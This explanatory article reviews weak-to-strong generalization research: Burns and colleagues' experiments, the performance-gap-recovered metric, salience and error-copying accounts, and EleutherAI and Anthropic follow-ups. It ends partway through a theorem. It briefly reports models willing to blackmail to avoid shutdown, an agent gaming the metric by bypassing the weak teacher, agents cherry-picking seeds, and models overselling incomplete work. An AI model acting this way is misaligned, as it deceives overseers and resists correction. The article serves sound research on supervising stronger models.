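# Does weak-to-strong training work because the strong model already holds the intended concept?

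## Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

When researchers train a strong language model on a weaker model's answers, including the wrong ones, the strong model often becomes more accurate than the weak one. This is called weak-to-strong generalization. It interests people who work on AI safety because humans would be the weaker supervisors of any model that surpassed them. Why it happens is unsettled. One popular explanation is that the strong model already has the right concept from its earlier training, so the weak model's answers only need to indicate which concept to use. If that is correct, flawed human supervision might work well even for very advanced models, but it might not if something else produces the gain.

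### Pretraining, finetuning and labels

A language model is a neural network, a large function with adjustable numbers, that takes in text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. Developers first *pretrain* it by running it on a very large amount of text and repeatedly adjusting those numbers to make the actual next word slightly more probable. Nobody labels the text for truth or quality at this stage, but predicting it well takes a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and everyday reasoning, and a large model learns much of this along the way.

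*Finetuning* is a second, much shorter round of training on a narrower task. It uses a set of examples, each with a *label*, the output the model should learn to give. In a science quiz, an example might be a question with one proposed answer, labeled 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training adjusts the model until its outputs come close to the labels. The labels may come from a reliable answer key, in which case researchers call them *ground truth*, or from a less reliable source, such as a hurried annotator or another model. The training procedure is the same either way and does not distinguish correct labels from wrong ones.

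### The experiment

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when the unreliable labels come from a much smaller model. The team, at OpenAI, had access to pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, which share a general architecture and a pretraining dataset but span seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. They describe the smallest supervisors as "GPT-2-level", after the model OpenAI released in 2019, although GPT-2 itself was not in the series.

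For each language task, they split the data in half, keeping examples that shared a question or passage in the same half. They finetuned a small model, the *weak supervisor*, on ground truth from one half. They then ran it on the other half and kept all its predictions, including the wrong ones, as the *weak labels*. Each label was a probability, so if the supervisor gave an answer a 70% probability of being correct, the label was 0.7.

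Next they took a larger pretrained model, the *strong student*, and finetuned it on the weak labels alone. For comparison, they finetuned another copy of the larger model on ground truth. Its accuracy is the *strong ceiling*, an estimate of the best this model can do on the task with perfect labels. Finally, they scored the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model against ground truth on fresh examples.

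The team summarised each run in one number, the *performance gap recovered* or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has closed 15 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, so its PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that equals its supervisor scores 0, one that equals the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0.

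Because PGR is a ratio, it can rank two students differently from plain accuracy, as it did in a side experiment by Burns and colleagues with image classifiers. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image recognition network from 2012, with 56.6% accuracy. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of about 58%. A more powerful student reached 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only about 42%. PGR is also noisy when the supervisor and ceiling are close together. If they are two points apart, one point of chance variation in the student's test accuracy changes PGR by 50 percentage points.

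### What the small model stands in for

The small model stands in for a human supervisor. Developers currently shape chatbots' behaviour largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's outputs and training reinforces what they rate highly. This works when the judges can tell good output from bad. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably say whether such code follows the user's instructions or is safe to run, so the reviewer's judgments would be weak labels, like the small model's in the experiment. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement released with the paper, states the hope that the strong model will do what the supervisor intended, even on problems where the supervisor's labels are incomplete or wrong.

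Researchers can't run that experiment directly, because a task that no human can judge has no answer key for scoring the student. If they replace the human with a small model, they can use a task with known answers and keep those answers from the student.

Using a weak model in place of human teachers has two problems that could make the results look better than they should. First, Burns and colleagues note that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, whereas their own students had no special preparation for predicting a small language model's mistakes. The students may therefore have been less likely to copy their teacher than future models would be with human teachers. The second problem is what Burns and colleagues call *pretraining leakage*. The pretraining text came from humans and very likely contained, in some form, good answers to many of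 the test tasks, which could make those answers unusually easy to bring out. The image experiment avoids the leakage problem because its students had learned from images without any classification labels, and they still beat AlexNet.

### Results by task

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every pairing that Burns and colleagues tried. How much they gained depended heavily on the task.

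The broadest test used 22 established datasets for language understanding, on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment. The team converted them to yes-or-no questions with the two answers about equally common, so guessing scores 50%. Even with very weak supervisors and much larger students, PGR stayed above 20%, and for the largest students it was often above 50%. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. Adding a training term that rewards confident predictions raised the median PGR for the widest gap between supervisor and student from about 25% to nearly 80%. The upward trend with student size is the most encouraging result, since the worry is about students far larger than today's.

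Results were different on chess puzzles from the website Lichess, where the models had to give the best next move from a written list of the moves so far. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were similar in size, but for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew. A large model without finetuning sometimes found more of the right moves than a copy finetuned on a much weaker supervisor's choices. So a student can outperform its supervisor even if training on the supervisor's labels brought out nothing that the model would not have produced without it.

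The weakest results came from reward modeling, the task closest to real alignment work. In RLHF, a reward model estimates which of two possible replies in a conversation a human rater preferred, and developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Using OpenAI's data from the development of ChatGPT, Burns and colleagues usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when student and supervisor were fairly close in size. They concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models, but did not settle why results on the language datasets were so much better.

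Researchers outside OpenAI have reproduced the basic effect. The research group EleutherAI used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to supervise a Llama 3 model with eight billion. The Llama model outperformed its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room for improvement. On four others, every model was already close to perfect. The gain varied widely across datasets, as it had for Burns and colleagues.

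More recently, the same setup has been used to test automated research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that searched for training methods with a higher PGR. On a dataset of chat preferences, a task much like reward modeling, two human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods. The Claude agents reached 0.97 after another five days, again with small open models as supervisor and student. Their best method carried over well to mathematics (0.94) and less well to coding (0.47). In a trial at production scale, however, one of the top methods improved Claude Sonnet 4 by only half a point, which is within the noise. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, who report this result in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the study's technical account, suspect that they failed to draw out the larger model's preferences properly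 and do not take the result as a fundamental limit.

The Anthropic study also revealed a problem with using PGR as evidence. On the mathematics task, one agent found that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it told the strong model to pick that answer and bypassed the weak teacher. The researchers caught this and disqualified the entry. A high PGR therefore reflects accuracy but does not establish that the weak labels were responsible for it, let alone how they worked.

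### Why any gain needs explaining

The student is trained only to predict the weak labels. If it learned to reproduce its supervisor's labels perfectly, on new examples as well as old ones, it would have exactly the supervisor's accuracy and a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues expect this outcome from plain finetuning with unlimited data. A positive PGR therefore means that the student has partly failed to meet its training objective.

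And it has to fail in a particular way. Go back to the supervisor that gets 60 answers out of 100 right. To reach 75, a student must disagree with it on at least 15 of the hundred questions, and those disagreements must fall mostly where the supervisor is wrong. Disagreeing at random would make things worse. On yes-or-no questions, reversing ten of the supervisor's answers at random would on average spoil six correct ones and repair only four. The student therefore needs some source of information about which labels to depart from, and the labels themselves don't supply it in any obvious way. (Students do copy some of the errors, and with large gaps between teacher and student the copying can get worse as training goes on.)

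Theorists are still studying why a student can outperform its weaker teacher. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) lists several mechanisms identified in earlier work, including stopping training early and differences between the features available to the two models. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines whether the student needs any such advantage, or could outperform its teacher with exactly the same capacity.

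Three accounts matter most for language models. The salience account, which Burns and colleagues proposed in the original paper, is that the pretrained student already represents the *intended concept*, the distinction the supervisor is trying to convey, so the weak labels only have to indicate which concept is meant. A rival account is that the student outperforms its supervisor because it cannot copy the supervisor's errors, which follow no pattern it can easily learn. The third account is a warning that, with human supervisors, a model that understands people well will find "what the human would say" easier to learn than the truth, so its gain over them will shrink or disappear.

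Both explanations could be true. A student could grasp the intended concept well and also be bad at copying errors, and each would reinforce the other. The explanations differ mostly in what they imply for future models supervised by humans. If the gain depends on errors being hard to copy, it is fragile, because the text that models learn from is full of human errors. If it depends on what the student learned in pretraining, more capable students might do better, provided that the intended concept stays easier to learn than the human's opinion of it. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) starts from the second explanation and treats the process as drawing out latent knowledge instead of teaching new capabilities.

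Much of this argument depends on *salience*, which is a loose term. Roughly, a concept is salient to a model if the model readily learns it over other concepts that fit the same training data about as well. EleutherAI compares salience to a prior in Bayesian statistics, which is how strongly someone believes something before seeing the evidence. On this view, the weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's flawed rules of thumb than for the truth, but the student's prior favors the truth so strongly that it learns the truth anyway.

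Burns and colleagues tried some indirect measures of salience, such as how well a model performs from a prompt alone, but they did not settle on a definition. They list "What is a good definition of 'salience'?" among the open questions at the end of their paper. This is a serious gap in the explanation, because if the only sign that a concept was salient is that the student learned it from bad labels, then calling it salient just redescribes the result. A useful definition would let researchers measure a concept's salience before any weak-to-strong training and use it to predict which tasks will have a high PGR and which, like reward modeling, will not.

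## The case that labels only point at a concept the model already has

Burns and colleagues argue that a model that can write a complicated program on request should also be able to tell whether the program does what the user asked. If so, the supervisor doesn't need to teach the model a new skill. On this salience account, the labels only need to identify which of the model's existing concepts the supervisor has in mind, and they can do that even if a fair number of them are wrong.

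Suppose you sort cards into two piles, one for grammatical Spanish sentences and one for ungrammatical ones, but your Spanish is so bad that you put one card in five in the wrong pile. A native speaker who watches for a few minutes and then takes over will probably sort better than you. She already knows Spanish, so she only needs to learn from you what the piles are for, and that is still fairly clear despite your mistakes.

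For a language model to behave like her, it must have learned the concept in pretraining, and the labels must fit that concept better than they fit unrelated ones. Training must also lead the model to use that concept, even though another one, "what this supervisor would say", fits the labels better still. Most of the disagreement is about this last requirement. The claim about pretraining is also uncertain, and Burns and colleagues present it as an intuition. A model might write good programs because good programs usually followed such requests in its training text, without separately representing whether a given program meets its request.

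John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) contains an early version of the argument, from three years before the OpenAI experiments. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain everything there is to know about trees, but it would be very hard to find "tree" in it. In some neural networks trained only to predict things, however, a single neuron or a simple pattern of activity responds to trees. Wentworth argues that this happens because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps whatever helps to predict distant things and drops the rest, and a predictor with limited computing power has to rely on such summaries. He put the chance that predictive training also produces a simple representation of human values at about 70%.

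He then imagined training such a system on human feedback, which is only a rough proxy for what people value. If the feedback is noisy enough, the system can't work out the process that produced it, so its existing model of human values is its best predictor of the feedback. The feedback must therefore be good enough to indicate human values but too noisy to reveal how people gave it. "This window may not even exist," he wrote, and he gave the whole path to an aligned system about a 10% chance.

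Theorists have since shown that the mechanism is possible. *A Statistical Framework for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) treats weak-to-strong training as transfer learning, in which a model applies what it learned on one task to another, and proves that weak feedback can draw out a pretrained model's latent knowledge. The proof doesn't establish whether this happened in OpenAI's models.

The argument may also imply a limit on what labels can achieve. A November 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, points out that if labels steer a student toward the closest match in its pretraining data, they can bring out roughly the best performance in that data and little more. In many fields that means the best human performance. Anything better would have to come from the general learning tendencies of the network's architecture. This limit would be a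 problem because the research aims to supervise models that surpass humans.

### Do pretrained models already understand human values?

Some researchers now hold a much broader version of this view. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), argues that models learn what is good and bad in pretraining, and that later training on values quickly pushes them toward the good. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), he says that pretraining on human data yields something that "understands human values fairly innately now". The article contrasts this with 2019, when leading researchers debated whether AI could ever understand human values. The dominant method then was reinforcement learning, and systems like AlphaGo Zero learned by playing millions of games against themselves. The article also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,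 who has written that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from pretraining.

Jan Leike, a co-author of the OpenAI paper who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, reported in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that simple interventions were very effective at making models behave better. In tests, earlier models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added some training examples, reinforcement learning prompts and synthetic reward data, and by its measures this kind of behavior fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward. The salience account would predict this, since a little data should be enough if the model already has the concept.

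But Leike adds that it would be pretty easy to make a malicious version of Claude in the same way. If so, the model learns many patterns of behavior in pretraining, good and bad, and a modest amount of further training selects one. That good behavior is easy to select is then weak evidence that the model favors it.

These statements may also not carry over to weak-to-strong training, because they describe models whose outputs people could mostly read and check. Leike himself called this alignment "on easy mode". In the harder case, supervisors can't check the outputs, and their mistakes go into the training data unnoticed. A model can also understand what people want without doing it. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) sets the optimistic arguments beside complaints that leading models already oversell incomplete work, which a model can do even when it knows what the user wanted.

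### Four meanings of "salient"

With no agreed definition of salience, researchers have used the term for at least four things:

- The model can do the task from a prompt, with no training.
- The model learns the task from a few correctly labeled examples.
- A simple linear classifier can read the answer from the model's internal activations.
- When several concepts fit the training data, training tends to settle on this one.

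Researchers can test prompting, few-label learning and linear readability on one concept at a time, but testing for learning bias requires comparing concepts. Of the four, only learning bias would explain why the student learns the truth rather than the supervisor's habits.

These properties often go together, but not always. The image models that outperformed AlexNet couldn't take written prompts, yet a linear classifier could read the right category from their activations more often than not. In chess, some large models could do the task from a prompt but still got worse when trained on a much weaker supervisor's choices.

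Learning a concept quickly doesn't ensure that the model learns the intended one either. A model might need only 20 labels to learn whether a review is positive, and only 20 to learn whether it is long. If every positive review in the training set is also long, you can't tell from those numbers which of the two it will learn. The same could happen with "this answer is correct" and "a human would call this answer correct". Both might be easy to prompt for and quick to learn, and the outcome would depend on which one training favored.

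### Salience as a prior

EleutherAI's comparison with Bayesian statistics makes the idea of learning bias more precise. The student starts with prior odds between two hypotheses, that the labels represent the truth and that they match what this supervisor would say. It multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the data is under one hypothesis than the other. The student outperforms its supervisor as long as its prior for the first hypothesis outweighs the labels' evidence for the second.

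Some made-up numbers show how long that might last. Suppose the truth disagrees with 10% of the labels, while a good model of the supervisor disagrees with only 1%. Suppose also that both hypotheses are calibrated, so the truth hypothesis gives a 90% probability to each label it predicts and the supervisor hypothesis gives 99%. The average log-probability of a label is then:

Truth: 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.325

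Supervisor: 0.99 × ln 0.99 + 0.01 × ln 0.01 ≈ −0.056

Each label therefore favors the supervisor hypothesis by about 0.27 *nats* on average. Nats measure evidence in natural logarithms, so 0.27 nats multiply the odds by about 1.3. If the truth starts with a lead of 100 nats, or odds of more than 10⁴³ to 1, the labels cancel that lead after about 370 examples (100/0.27). Doubling the lead to 200 nats would only double the number of labels needed.

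Most of this evidence comes from the supervisor's mistakes. Each mistake that only the supervisor hypothesis predicts adds about 2.3 nats, compared with about 0.1 for a label that both hypotheses predict. This example also has a version of Wentworth's window, since there must be enough labels to rule out unrelated concepts but fewer than about 370.

Real students don't seem to work this way. OpenAI's chess students trained on 50,000 puzzles, and at the same rate, that many labels would outweigh a head start of 13,000 nats. Real students differ partly because gradient training is not exact Bayesian inference. It adjusts the pretrained network in small steps for a limited time. A concept that needs only small adjustments can dominate early, and training may end before the network has built a good model of the supervisor. So the "prior" may actually reflect how quickly training can reach each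 concept.

The student may also lack a good model of its supervisor. In the LessWrong essay's coin example, a weak model is undecided between "always heads" and "always tails", so labels drawn from it one at a time look like random flips. A larger model could contain both hypotheses and still lack the fair-coin hypothesis it would need to imitate the labels. This fits the rival account, in which students do better because they can't copy their supervisor's errors.

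The essay also proposes a remedy for students that can copy them. Training would treat each label as *virtual evidence*, which shifts the odds by a limited amount, and would shrink those shifts to keep their total below a fixed limit. In the example above, a limit of 50 nats would keep the truth ahead no matter how many labels arrived. The author describes the details as rushed and doesn't claim the method offers any more hope of superhuman performance.

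### Prompting with five examples

Burns and colleagues tested how much the models could do from a prompt on seven of the language datasets. For the science quiz, the prompt explained that a question and an answer would follow, and told the model to respond with 1 if the answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Sometimes the prompt also included five labeled examples.

Most of the models did poorly either way, but accuracy rose sharply with size. On many of the tasks, the largest models given five correct examples did about as well as copies finetuned on ground truth. Five yes-or-no labels contain at most five bits of information, far too little to teach a model science. On these tasks, at least, the largest models must already have had nearly everything they needed.

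The team then used a weak supervisor's labels in the prompt. Accuracy was lower than with correct labels and rose with better supervisors, so label errors mattered even with only five examples. For the largest students, though, prompting with weak labels matched or beat plain finetuning on them. Finetuning with the added confidence term generally did better than both.

This is good evidence that labels can work mainly by indicating the task. Pretraining leakage weakens it, though, and Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage helps prompting even more than it helps finetuning. Prompting might work much less well on a question that no human had written a good answer to.

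### Making a concept more salient without labels

The same team also tried to increase salience directly in reward modeling, where the results had been worst. They borrowed an idea from earlier research showing that a language model trained only to predict the text of online reviews comes to represent clearly whether a review is positive.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes an extra step called *generative finetuning*. Before the usual weak-to-strong training, the researchers trained the models to predict the text of the conversations and candidate replies in the ChatGPT preference data, ignoring which replies people had preferred. This text should not have revealed the preferences, because it included even the replies that raters ranked worst.

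PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. The extra step also helped models trained on ground truth, so the team applied it to the ceiling model too, and PGR still improved. They then added early stopping at the point where ground-truth accuracy was highest, which a real supervisor couldn't do because it requires the withheld answers. Together, the two changes brought PGR to about 30–40%, comparable to the results on chess and the language datasets.

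Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a controlled test of the salience account, because the students learned better from weak labels after seeing more relevant unlabeled text. But nobody measured whether the concept of a preferred reply had become more salient, so the only evidence that it had was the higher PGR that salience was supposed to explain. Some of the replies also came from humans or stronger models, so the students may have learned from the text what good replies look like. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and compare it to pretraining leakage.

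### Rewarding the student's own answers

Their most successful method on the language datasets was the *confidence loss*. In training, a loss is the number that the procedure tries to make smaller. The usual loss penalizes the student for departing from the weak labels, and this one also penalizes it for being unsure of its own answers:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

Here f(x) is the student's probability that the answer is correct, f̂(x) is that probability rounded to 1 if it is above a threshold and to 0 otherwise, and f_w(x) is the weak label. CE is cross-entropy, the standard penalty for a gap between a prediction and its target. α sets how much weight the student's own answers get.

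This is equivalent to training on a weighted average of the weak label and the student's rounded answer. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, with a threshold of 0.5. Training on the weak label alone would pull the student toward 0.3. If α, the weight on the student's rounded answer, is 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, so the student keeps its answer and becomes slightly more confident.

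The team raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so early training relied mostly on the weak labels. They also used outside information to set the threshold. They knew that the datasets were balanced, so they set it so that half of each batch counted as correct. This usually made little difference, but in a few cases it helped significantly.

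The confidence loss raised median PGR to nearly 80% for the widest gap between supervisor and student. Apart from the balanced threshold, it adds only the student's own predictions to the weak labels. Those predictions must have been considerably better than the labels, which is hard to explain unless the largest students had a good grasp of the tasks. For smaller students, the method did slightly worse than plain finetuning, as you would expect if they had less of the concept to reinforce.

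The result is weaker evidence about why students outperform their supervisors in plain finetuning, where nothing rewards them for disagreeing. It also fits the rival account, since Burns and colleagues found that the confidence loss worked mainly by making students copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

EleutherAI tested the same loss on its 21 datasets. The loss beat plain training on 16 of them, but only by small margins. If the loss had no effect, a result at least this favorable would occur about 13.5% of the time according to one standard statistical test and about 8% according to another. EleutherAI also tried a version that didn't round the student's answers and another that trained only on examples where the student was still unsure. Neither was convincingly better than plain training. These findings are consistent with OpenAI's result, because EleutherAI estimates that OpenAI's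 charts show little benefit for models as small as the ones EleutherAI used.

In another experiment, EleutherAI tried to keep the student closer to its prior by using the trained student to relabel its own training data, then training a fresh copy on the new labels. If the first student was better than its supervisor, a second one that copied it perfectly would do at least as well as the first. Two rounds of this produced no consistent improvement. EleutherAI also expects that over many rounds the student would drift toward whatever concept is most salient to it, even if that concept is unrelated to the task. The confidence loss carries a similar risk, since it strengthens the student's predictions without checking that they reflect the intended concept.

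EleutherAI suggests from these mostly negative results that plain weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. But EleutherAI's student models often still fell short of the ceiling, so the suggestion holds only if the ceiling model learned part of its advantage from the correct labels. Burns and colleagues, however, intended the ceiling to represent everything the strong model knows. If EleutherAI is right, any method that only draws out existing knowledge may be unable to reach a PGR of 1.

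### Does salience explain chess and reward modeling?

A good theory of salience would explain why PGR was so much lower in reward modeling and why it fell in chess as the student models got larger. Both have plausible explanations. A rater's preference between replies depends on a mixture of helpfulness, tone and personal taste, and perhaps no single concept in the model matches that mixture. In chess, the puzzles ask for the best move, but the pretraining data contained only games by players rated at least 1800, a strong club level, and recorded the moves they actually made. The model may therefore have been more familiar with what a decent player would do than with what the best move is.

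But the theory that labels only point at a concept the model already has could just as easily have predicted good results for reward modeling. Text written by people is full of conversations and reactions to what others have said. If pretrained models understand human values "fairly innately", human preferences between two replies should be among the easiest things to draw out of them, but in OpenAI's experiments they were the hardest. Because the theory can accommodate either result, it doesn't explain the one that occurred. The generative finetuning experiment supports the theory a little, because the team predicted in advance that more exposure to the conversations would raise PGR.

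Chess is a bigger problem for the account. As models got larger, they found more of the right moves when prompted without finetuning, but PGR for any given supervisor fell. If "salient" means that a model can do the task when prompted, the account wrongly predicts that PGR would rise.

Another chess experiment removed the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues finetuned models on easy puzzles with correct answers, then tested them on hard ones. The models improved on average, but on the hard puzzles they did about as well as models with no finetuning, or slightly worse. Easy examples should have been enough if labels only needed to indicate "find the best move". Training seems instead to have shifted the models toward moves that solve easy puzzles. The models may have had no more chess knowledge to bring out, but then labels that indicated the task more clearly wouldn't have helped on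 hard puzzles either.

Label quality also mattered. In a method called *bootstrapping*, the team placed two models of intermediate size between the supervisor and the student. Each one learned from the model below it, then labeled new puzzles for the model above. This raised PGR in chess, especially for the largest students, but helped only slightly in early tests on the language datasets and not at all in reward modeling. On the language datasets, PGR also rose with the size of the supervisor. If labels only identified the task, more accurate labels would help little once the task was clear.

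Researchers could test the account more fairly by measuring how well a model does each task from a prompt, or how many correct labels it needs to learn the task, and checking whether either measure predicts PGR across many datasets. Burns and colleagues had prompting results for seven tasks but reported averages, which can't show whether the tasks that were easiest to prompt also had the highest PGR.

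### What the Claude agents' methods relied on

The low results in reward modeling may be due more to training methods than to what models know. In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, Claude agents reached 0.97 on a similar task, compared with 0.23 for the human researchers. The student was a Qwen model with four billion parameters, and the supervisor had half a billion. The search took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

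Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. The method that scored 0.93 first searches the strong model's activations, without using any labels, for a direction that behaves like a consistent judgment about which of two replies is better. The search doesn't show which end of the direction means "better", so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the weak labels. The labels supply a single bit of information at this step, so they do almost nothing except point at one end of a direction already found in the model.

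After finding a direction, the method also trains the student on the weak labels, giving most weight to those that agree with that direction. It then adjusts the student further, without labels, by rewarding confident answers that stay the same when the two replies swap places.

Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, comes close to implementing EleutherAI's Bayesian picture. It asks the untrained strong model which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders, and treats the answers as a prior. It then estimates how reliable each weak label is and combines the label with the prior using Bayes' rule, so that the strong model's answer prevails when a label looks unreliable. The student trains on the corrected labels. A third method, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps only the half of the weak labels that best match how the strong model already groups the examples.

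All three use the strong model's existing representations to correct or filter the supervisor, and they could hardly have worked if those representations held nothing useful about the task. But a method that didn't examine them reached 0.68, nearly three times the human result, just by changing the order of the training data. It trained the student first on the labels the supervisor was most confident about, then on the full set. The exact scores also deserve some caution, because the agents could submit unlimited attempts to the server that calculated PGR, and some tried many random seeds and kept the best.

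Held-out tasks gave clearer evidence about salience. The agents' best method worked on both mathematics and coding. It scored lower on coding, but still about double the best human-tuned result. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to the method's heavy reliance on what the strong model can do without training, which was much weaker in coding than in mathematics. In this case, the model's prompted performance was a useful guide to whether the method would transfer. It may not be a guide to plain finetuning, which doesn't use the model's prompted answers directly.

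The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 failed for a similar reason. According to Anthropic's announcement, it used the agents' most effective method, which the technical account identifies as the Bayesian one that had scored 0.78. On the production data, the base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers had asked the model only for a single letter, A or B. They had not yet tried letting it reason first, which might have brought out a stronger preference.

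## The case that students do better because they cannot copy the errors

Suppose 100 yes-or-no questions look much alike to a student model. The correct answer to each is yes, but the weak supervisor labels 30 of them no. If those 30 mistakes are random, the student can't distinguish the mislabeled questions from the others, so it fits the labels best by giving every question a 70% probability of yes. When it then picks the more likely answer to each question, it answers yes every time and gets all 100 right.

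Now suppose the supervisor tends to overlook the word "not", and its 30 mistakes are on the 30 questions that contain it. A student that can detect the word fits the labels better by answering no to those questions. It then scores 70%, the same as its supervisor.

An alternative to the salience account is that students do better than their supervisors because many of the supervisors' mistakes resemble random errors. Mistakes that the student can't predict average out, and the student learns the ones it can predict. On this view, the pattern of the supervisor's mistakes matters more than what the student learned about the task in pretraining.

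### Students learn some errors during training

If students can learn some of their supervisor's mistakes, too much training on weak labels should make them worse. Burns and colleagues saw this happen when the student was much larger than its supervisor. The student's accuracy on ground truth often rose at first and then fell, well before the student had seen all the training examples once. When the two were close in size, accuracy typically kept rising. Because the student had not seen any example twice, it was probably learning general patterns in the supervisor's mistakes rather than memorizing repeated examples, as in ordinary overfitting.

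On the language datasets, stopping training when ground-truth accuracy was highest gave a performance gap recovered (PGR) about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. A real supervisor could instead stop when the student best matches weak labels on held-out examples, but this gave a PGR about 10 points lower than stopping at the highest ground-truth accuracy. Both gaps may be slightly too high, because the highest of many noisy measurements is likely to be high partly by chance.

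In reward modeling, stopping training at the ideal time added only about 5 points, so errors learned late in training explain little of the poor results. The students may have copied mistakes from the start, or they may never have had a good representation of what the raters preferred.

The team also measured *agreement*, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. If the supervisor is right on 60 questions out of 100, a perfect student agrees with it on exactly those 60. A student that agrees with it on 80 must be repeating at least 20 of its mistakes. With plain finetuning, agreement was consistently high and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, so the students were copying some errors. In a few cases, the confidence loss lowered agreement below the student's own accuracy, so the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched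 the supervisor's.

Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to copy them and their training was not stopped early. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited finetuning data. Researchers in knowledge distillation, who usually train small models on the outputs of large ones, had also noticed that students often fail to match their teachers' predictions even when they have the capacity to.

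On yes-or-no questions, this trend is weak evidence for the rival account, because rejecting a supervisor's wrong answer means giving the right one. If larger students are more accurate where the supervisor is wrong, they must agree less with its mistakes, whether they understand the task better or are unable to copy the mistakes. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to change the mistakes while keeping the task and the student the same.

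### Same accuracy, different mistakes

Burns and colleagues did this with science-quiz questions. They ran the questions through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal activations, a long list of numbers for each question. Both supervisors and students were linear classifiers, which multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. Each student could use the whole list, while each supervisor could use only the first part. A student could therefore reproduce any supervisor exactly by giving the remaining numbers zero weight.

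The supervisors learned from 10,000 correctly labeled questions and then labeled another 13,000 for the students. The students barely improved on their supervisors. They agreed with the supervisors' labels far more often than those labels were correct. The team attributes the remaining disagreement to limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

Next, the team replaced the supervisors' labels with new ones, made by flipping correct labels at random until their accuracy matched the supervisors'. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels.

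A third version combined the two kinds of mistake. The team took the labels from a supervisor that used 300 of the numbers and flipped some of them at random. The student recovered to about the accuracy this supervisor had before the flipping, but did not improve further. It had filtered out the random flips, which it couldn't predict, but kept the supervisor's predictable errors.

All three versions used the same activations and questions, so the correct answer was equally easy to read from the activations in each. Yet the gain ranged from almost nothing to large. Salience can't explain this difference if it is a property of the target concept alone. But the setting is artificial, because these supervisors worked from part of the student's own activations, which made their mistakes unusually easy for the student to copy. A small model with its own pretraining might make mistakes that have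 no simple counterpart in the student.

In a broader test, the team made several sets of labels for each language dataset, all with as many errors as a real weak model's labels. In one set, the errors were on random examples. In the others, they were on the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, the examples where the strong ceiling model was least confident, or, in a nearly adversarial case, the examples where it was most confidently correct.

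These sets were equally accurate, but the results and the course of training differed greatly between them. With labels from a real weak model, students often improved for a while before they began to learn its errors. They learned the errors on long prompts much faster, as expected, because length is easy to detect. With random errors, accuracy often improved throughout training. When the team made copying trivial by writing the supervisor's answer into the prompt, the gain almost disappeared. Burns and colleagues point out that anyone can get good results by choosing convenient errors such as random noise, but that the structure of human errors is what ultimately matters.

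The team tried to exploit this by making real weak labels harder to copy, using added random noise. The students matched the labels less closely, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate. The mixed experiment suggests that this is because the added noise averages out and leaves the supervisor's original mistakes as predictable as before.

### A bound on the student's error

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this idea into a theorem. It concerns models that predict a number, such as how soluble a molecule is, and measures error as the average squared difference between the prediction and the true value. Disagreement is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. Under conditions explained below,

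student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the student's disagreement with the supervisor after training is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has zero disagreement, so the bound does not guarantee any improvement.

The proof treats every possible way of answering the questions as a point in space, where the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their answers. The true answers are one point and the supervisor's answers are another. Finetuning can move the student only to a limited set of points, and training on weak labels moves it to the point in that set nearest the supervisor.

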